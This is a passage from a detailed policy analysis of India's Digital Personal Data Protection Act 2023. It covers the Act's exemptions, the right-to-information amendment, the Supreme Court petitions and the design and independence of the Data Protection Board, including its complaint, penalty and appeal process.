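The government has similar discretion over the private sector. Under the 2022 draft, it could exempt companies or classes of companies from several duties, including notice, accuracy, deletion, access and the special rules for children, based only on the "volume and nature" of the data they processed. The Act keeps these criteria but removes the children's rules from the list of duties that can be waived. A small firm may reasonably need relief from paperwork, but its size is a poor measure of the danger to its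 customers, since a startup with ten employees can run an app that tracks pregnancies.

The Act also includes a broader power that the 2022 draft lacked. For five years after the Act commences, the government may declare that any provision, including the rules for children, does not apply to a company or class of companies for a set period. The Act gives no criteria for these exemptions.

The research exemption covers research, archiving and statistics, provided that nobody uses the data to make decisions about a particular person. It lets a university study hospital records to compare treatments, but does not let an insurer use those records to raise a patient's premium. The 2019 Bill would have made the regulator check, among other things, that anonymised data would not serve the purpose and that the research posed no risk of significant harm. The Act has no such check, but the Rules require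 researchers to process data lawfully, protect it with security safeguards and use no more of it than the research needs. The exemption covers commercial researchers as well as universities.

The 2022 draft allowed transfers of data only to countries that the government had approved after weighing "such factors as it may consider necessary". The Act instead lets a company send data to any country that the government has not restricted. This suits businesses that store data on foreign servers, but they cannot predict which countries the government will restrict, because the Act lists no factors for the decision. Under the Rules, the government may also set conditions on making data available to foreign states, and may require the largest or riskiest companies to keep specified data in India.

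### Journalism and the right to information

The 2018 draft and the 2019 Bill exempted journalism if journalists followed an ethics code. This condition addressed a fair concern that anyone could publish private information, such as a neighbour's medical history, and claim it was journalism. The 2022 draft dropped the exemption, and the Act did not restore it.

Without an exemption, a reporter who investigates a builder for bribery may need the builder's consent to process his personal data. The Digital News Publishers Association told the Supreme Court that this amounts to pre-censorship, according to *Ambani, Adani-linked media groups among petitioners challenging data protection law* (Roy and Chatterjee, 2026). The association's 21 members include The Hindu, The Indian Express and companies from the Ambani and Adani groups, two of India's largest conglomerates.

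The Act also changed the Right to Information Act. Section 8(1)(j) of that law used to exempt personal information only if it had no relationship to public activity or interest, or if disclosure would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy. The official still had to release it if the larger public interest justified disclosure. A proviso added that officials could not deny a citizen information that they could not deny to Parliament. The new clause drops these qualifications and exempts "information which relates to personal information". An official can now refuse on that ground to say whether a public engineer has the degree his job requires, whereas under the old wording the person asking could argue that the engineer's qualifications concerned a public activity.

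In its press release on the final Rules, the government replied by pointing to section 8(2) of the Right to Information Act, which still lets an authority disclose exempt information when the public interest outweighs the harm. Vaishnaw also told Ramesh in April 2025 that information other laws require officials to publish would remain available.

Both replies have some merit, but they leave the applicant worse off. Under section 8(2), an authority "may" release the information, so she starts from a refusal and has to ask for an exception. Vaishnaw's assurance helps her only when another legal duty to publish exists. The petitioners in the Supreme Court argue that section 8(2) does not save the amendment, according to the law firm Fox Mandal's *SC Hears Petitions Challenging DPDP Act Provisions Diluting the RTI*.

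### The challenge in the Supreme Court

Venkatesh Nayak, a right-to-information activist, filed the lead petition on 2 February 2026. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2026), he challenges the right-to-information amendment, the exemptions for state agencies and criminal investigations, and the government's power to demand information. He also objects to how the government appoints the Data Protection Board and to the law's failure to define the "significant" breaches that attract penalties.

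The case against the state exemptions closely resembles CCG's. Nayak argues that they permit disproportionate surveillance because the Act provides neither objective scrutiny nor a way to review them. In another petition, Geeta Sheshu and a co-petitioner argue that the Act retreats from *Puttaswamy* and from the Srikrishna Committee's report. Fox Mandal lists other petitions from the news platform The Reporters' Collective and from the National Campaign for People's Right to Information.

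On 16 February the Court asked the government to respond but refused to suspend the provisions. Rediff's *SC to hear pleas against Digital Personal Data Protection Act* (2026) reported that the Court would not "thwart a regime introduced by Parliament" before hearing the case. The three judges referred the matter to a larger bench, as Jain's *'Some Creases To Be Ironed Out,' Supreme Court Refers Pleas* (2026) also reported, but the benches that heard it in August and October still had three judges each.

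The hearing on 7 August focused on the right to information. Roy reports in *Can there be blanket ban on disclosure of personal information?* that Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked whether Parliament could ban all disclosure of personal information or had to take a proportionate approach. He also raised a question of equality, because the data protection law covers only digital data while the Right to Information Act also covers paper files. A law that treats the two differently needs a clear distinction with a rational link to its purpose. Prashant Bhushan, for the petitioners, argued that the amendment goes beyond the scope of the data protection law, because the new clause exempts all personal information, including information held only on paper.

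Bhushan also relied on a 2019 ruling, *CPIO v. Subhash Chandra Agarwal*, in which the Court balanced privacy against the right to information. This is probably the petitioners' strongest ground, since the new clause removes the test officials used to balance the two. The petitioners also argue that privacy can never justify limiting the right to information, because the constitution's list of permitted restrictions omits it. That argument looks weaker, since the Court has recognised both as fundamental rights and has to reconcile them.

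The government had not filed its written reply by the August hearing. On 27 October the Court took up the news publishers' petition and again declined to suspend the law without hearing the government, but it issued notice on their request for a stay. Hindustan Times' *Data protection law challenge* (2026) reported that the judges stressed the balance between privacy and press freedom and set the next hearing for 17 November.

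The refusal of a stay affects some petitioners sooner than others. Publishers will not have to give notice or erase personal data under the Act until May 2027, so the Court still has time to rule before then. But the right-to-information amendment has been in force since November 2025, and officials can already use it to refuse requests.

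## The Data Protection Board, complaints and remedies

From May 2027, people will be able to complain to the Data Protection Board of India when an organisation breaks the Act. Public hospitals, state-owned banks and the Aadhaar authority hold personal data on much of the population, and the Board can fine these state bodies unless the government has exempted them. CCG therefore wanted judges to have a say in who sits on the Board.

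### Who chooses the members

In every version of the law, the central government makes the final appointment. Most versions also have a committee that recommends candidates, and its membership has changed a great deal. The last column shows how many seats the executive (ministers and their officials) holds or appoints people to.

| Version | Selection committee | Executive's seats |
|---|---|---|
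| 2018 draft | Chief Justice of India or another Supreme Court judge; Cabinet Secretary; an expert named by the judge in consultation with the Cabinet Secretary | 1 of 3 |
| 2019 Bill | Cabinet Secretary; the secretaries for legal affairs and MeitY | 3 of 3 |
| 2021 Bill | The same three; the Attorney General; an expert and the directors of a technology institute and a management institute, all chosen by the government | 7 of 7 |
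| 2022 draft | None | Government decides alone |
| CCG's proposal | Chief Justice or a nominated judge; two experts named by the Chief Justice; two others | At most 2 of 5 |
| Final Rules, for the chairperson | Cabinet Secretary; the secretaries for legal affairs and MeitY; two experts | 5 of 5 |
| Final Rules, for other members | The secretaries for MeitY and legal affairs; two experts | 4 of 4 |

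The joint committee's version looks broader than the 2019 Bill's, and its technology institute director may well disagree with a ministry, but the government would have picked that director. The government also picks the two experts in the final Rules, whose field must be one it considers useful to the Board. *Cabinet Secretary to head Search panel for India's new data protection board* (Bose, 2025) called the search panel for the chairperson "high-powered". That is accurate, but all of the panel's power comes from the government. Sonal Verma's comparison of the draft and final Rules found no change to this rule after the consultation.

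The 2022 draft also left the members' terms of office and the grounds for removing them to later rules. PRS Legislative Research's *The Draft Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2022* pointed out that the statutes on the telecom regulator and the Competition Commission themselves specify both. The Act itself now limits removal to listed grounds, such as insolvency or abuse of position, and requires the government to hear the member first.

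The term of office is a weaker point. Members serve for two years and the government may reappoint them, whereas members of the Competition Commission serve for five, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2023*. A member hearing a complaint against a ministry in her second year therefore knows that the government will decide whether she is reappointed. Members also need the government's permission to take any job in the year after they leave, and the Board needs government approval to hire staff. Siddiqui (2026) wrote in *Is India's Data Protection Board Independent Enough To Protect You?* that people usually assume a regulator created by law is independent, and that this Act is likely to be the exception.

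### The tribunal cases and the European Union

CCG based its proposal on two Supreme Court judgments about tribunals, the specialised bodies that decide disputes outside the ordinary courts. In *Sampath Kumar*, in the 1980s, the Court accepted that a tribunal could take over disputes about government employment from the High Courts. It wanted the government to consult the Chief Justice on appointments or use a selection committee headed by a senior judge. In *Rojer Mathew* (2019), it struck down rules that had given the executive too much control over appointments to a range of tribunals. In both cases, the Court reasoned that the government is often a party before tribunals, and a party should not choose its judge. In *Rojer Mathew*, the Court also criticised short terms with the possibility of reappointment, an arrangement the Act later adopted for the Board.

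These judgments help CCG only if the Board is quasi-judicial, meaning that it decides disputes much as a court does without being one. CCG assumes that it is, but according to one sentence in the summary of its submission, the draft did not design the Board as a quasi-judicial body. That sentence may be a slip, or a complaint that the draft gave the Board the work of a court without the safeguards. In either case, the government could easily cite it to argue that the judgments do not apply.

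The Board's powers support CCG's main argument better than CCG's summary does. Under the Act, as published on India Code, the Board can summon witnesses, examine them on oath and demand documents. It must hear the accused organisation and give reasons, and it can impose heavy penalties. Civil courts may not hear matters within the Board's powers.

But many Indian regulators impose penalties without judges on their selection committees, and the tribunals in the two cases resembled courts more than the Board does. The Act also sends appeals to an existing tribunal chaired by a senior judge, which can correct the Board's mistakes. The judgments are a good argument for putting a judge on the committee, but they probably do not require one. The Competition Commission, which also investigates and fines companies, is a closer model, and the Chief Justice or his nominee chairs its selection committee.

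CCG's other argument concerned trade with Europe. The European Union lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection the European Commission has found adequate. The Commission considers, among other things, whether the country has an independent supervisory authority with real enforcement powers. Indian outsourcing firms that handle European customers' records would gain from an adequacy decision, because without one their clients have to rely on special contract clauses or similar safeguards.

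European law, however, allows member states' governments, rather than judges, to appoint the members of data protection authorities, provided that the procedure is transparent, the term lasts at least four years and the authority chooses its own staff. The adequacy argument is therefore stronger against the Board's two-year term and the government's control over hiring than against the selection committee. A more independent Board would also not be enough by itself to secure an adequacy decision, because the Commission examines state access to personal data too, and the Act's exemptions for state agencies would count against India.

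### The case for a small, digital Board

MeitY wanted the Board to have a much lighter role than the Data Protection Authority of the earlier bills, which would have written regulations and supervised companies as well as punishing them. *Citizens' Data Security and Privacy* (2023), a report by the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, sets out the ministry's reasons. The bill would lay down principles while "avoiding a prescriptive approach and intrusive regulation". The Board would handle each complaint online from filing to decision, and mediation and voluntary promises by companies would settle many disputes faster. Breaches would lead to fines but not criminal charges.

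Much of this is sensible. A customer in a small town who wants a shop to delete her phone number should not have to hire a lawyer or travel to Delhi. The Press Information Bureau says she will be able to file and track her complaint through a website or mobile app. A small company would also rather deal with a body that acts on complaints than one that inspects it and keeps issuing new regulations.

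The main weakness of the design is that the Act gives the Board no general power to open an inquiry on its own initiative. The Board can open one when an organisation reports a data breach, when an affected person complains, or when a government or court refers a matter to it. If a company secretly sells the locations of its app's users, the users won't know to complain, and the company has no reason to report itself. The Board will also be small, with a chairperson and four members for a country that had over 800 million internet users when the parliamentary committee reported.

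### One complaint from start to finish

Suppose a clinic's booking app leaks a patient's diagnosis, her employer learns of it and she loses her job. Under the 2022 draft, she would have had to complain to the clinic first, and could have gone to the Board if the clinic did not reply within seven days. The Act also requires her to complain to the clinic first, but the final Rules let the clinic set its own time limit of up to ninety days.

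The 2022 draft prohibited data principals from making false or frivolous complaints, giving false particulars or hiding material information, with a penalty of up to 10,000 rupees. If the patient had booked under an invented name because she feared this kind of leak, her complaint could have exposed her to that penalty. CCG asked MeitY to delete the whole clause on these duties. The ministry argued that they keep personal data reliable, but that hardly matters for booking a blood test, as it does for a passport application.

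The Act kept the duties and the penalty but narrowed the wording. It forbids impersonating another person, which probably does not cover using an invented name, and it forbids hiding information only for identity papers and other state-issued documents. The clinic must still comply with the Act even if the patient has failed in her duties. It is not clear how the Board would penalise her, because the Act's list of matters for inquiry covers breaches by organisations but not by individuals.

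Next, the Board decides whether there are sufficient grounds for an inquiry. The 2022 draft let it assign proceedings to a single member, who could close the case at this point with written reasons. One member can work through simple complaints quickly, but nobody else is there to catch a mistake or bias. The Act keeps this arrangement and lets the chairperson decide which member hears each case. Only one member of the Board has to be an expert in law, so the person who hears the patient's case may have no legal training.

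In an inquiry, the patient has to show more than a breach. Under the 2022 draft, the Board could close the case if it found the clinic's non-compliance was not "significant", a word the draft did not define. The leak of one diagnosis may look minor compared with the theft of a million phone numbers, although it cost this patient her job. The Act still allows a penalty only for a significant breach and does not define the term, which is one of the complaints now before the Supreme Court. It requires the Board to consider the gravity of the breach and the type of data when setting the amount of a penalty, but not when deciding whether to impose one. The Board can still order the clinic to remedy a lesser breach.

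The 2022 draft also let the Board warn a complainant or charge her costs if it found that her complaint had no merit. The threat of costs could have deterred many honest people, whose complaints sometimes turn out to be wrong, particularly when the company has all the records. The Act limits warnings and costs to complaints that are "false or frivolous". This removes much of the risk, though a nervous complainant may not notice the difference.

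The clinic can offer a voluntary undertaking, such as a promise to encrypt its records within six months. Once the Board accepts, it cannot continue proceedings on the matters the undertaking covers unless the clinic breaks it. This may fix the software sooner than a long dispute over a fine would. But the Act does not require the Board to consult the patient first or to publish the undertaking. The 2022 draft allowed undertakings at any stage, while the Act allows them only once proceedings have begun.

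### Penalties, compensation and appeals

If the case is pursued to the end, the clinic could face a penalty of up to 2.5 billion rupees for inadequate security and up to 2 billion for failing to report the breach. The 2022 draft capped the overall penalty at 5 billion rupees, as Inc42's *Digital Personal Data Protection Bill* reported. The Act drops that cap but lets the government double any penalty in the schedule by notification, so the maximum for a security failure could still rise to 5 billion. Because the amounts are fixed, they are a far greater burden for a hospital than for a global technology company. The 2019 Bill had followed European law in linking the highest fines to worldwide turnover.

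If the Board has imposed monetary penalties on a company at least twice, it may advise the government to block public access to the company's service. The government may do so after hearing the company.

None of this money reaches the patient, because penalties go into the Consolidated Fund of India, the central government's main account. A fine paid by a central ministry more or less returns to the account it came from. The 2019 Bill would have let people claim compensation for harm, and the joint committee wanted to keep that right. The 2022 draft left it out. CCG objected, but the Act did not restore it.

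The Act also repeals section 43A of the Information Technology Act, which makes companies pay compensation when their negligent security causes someone a loss. That section covers only sensitive personal data and does not apply to most public bodies. It remains available until the repeal takes effect in May 2027. After that, the patient could try to sue the clinic for damages in a civil court. She could argue that the Act's bar on civil suits covers only matters within the Board's powers, and that compensation is not one of them. The clinic would probably argue that the leak itself is such a matter, and the courts might take years to settle the question.

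The loss of compensation harms the patient and also weakens enforcement. The Board depends on complaints, and people have less reason to spend time and accept some risk bringing one when any fine goes to the state.

The 2022 draft sent appeals to the High Courts, but the Act moved back towards the earlier bills and sends them to the Telecom Disputes Settlement and Appellate Tribunal, a specialised body that is supposed to decide within six months. Either side has sixty days to appeal. The High Courts have stronger constitutional protection from the government and sit all over the country, but they have long backlogs. The tribunal is the more practical choice for a dispute about encryption, if it has enough members to keep to its timetable.

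### Rules made by the ministry

CCG's objection to delegated legislation underlies all these points. CCG complained that the 2022 draft left the government to decide matters of substance, as well as the details that ministries everywhere settle because a parliament cannot debate them all. The matters of substance included who would sit on the Board and how the government could remove its members. The government would also be writing rules for itself, because it processes more personal data than almost anyone else.

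The Act settles more of these questions, but it still lets the government make rules on twenty-five listed subjects, plus a catch-all. The government must publish rules in draft and lay the final rules before Parliament, which can change or annul them. Even so, MeitY added the one-year retention requirement after the consultation on the draft. Most notifications need not go before Parliament, so the government can exempt an intelligence agency without showing Parliament the order.

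CCG wanted a regulator that could make its own regulations, as the Data Protection Authority in the earlier bills could. It would learn from the complaints it received and could, for example, tell clinics what counts as adequate encryption. But its regulations would also be delegated legislation, and voters cannot remove a regulator. Moving the power from MeitY to the Board would achieve little if the same officials chose the Board, so this proposal depends on CCG's selection committee.

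The more the Board writes rules and supervises companies, the less it resembles a tribunal, and the harder it is to argue from the tribunal cases that the Constitution requires judges to help choose its members. The 2018 draft and the 2019 Bill partly addressed this by giving the Authority separate adjudicating officers to decide on penalties and compensation. CCG could have proposed the same division alongside its selection committee and relied less on the claim that the whole body was quasi-judicial.

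### The Board in late 2026

The government established the Board in law by notification on 13 November 2025, according to Taxscan's *Centre Notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025, Data Protection Board Established*. MeitY did not invite applications for the chairperson and the four other posts until 6 May 2026, and gave candidates thirty days. An official told Hindustan Times (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026) that the government had not finalised the appointments by 14 November.

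On the same day, the ministry's top official launched a website where companies can apply to become consent managers, as IANS reported in *Personal data protection* (2026). The Board is supposed to assess the applications. Nisha Verma (2026), in *DPDP Dilemma*, asked whether it was ready. It was not, because it had no members to approve them.

The vacancies matter less for ordinary complaints, at least for now, because the Board's power to hear them does not begin until May 2027. Some courts seem to have referred people to the Board before it could hear their complaints. *India's Data Protection Board* (Chaudhary, 2026) described a "growing body of case law" making such referrals, but no one at the Board could have heard these cases in the autumn of 2026.

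Members will also need time to hire staff, with the government's approval, and set up procedures. If the government appoints them in December 2026, they will have served about five months of their two-year terms before the public can bring complaints.
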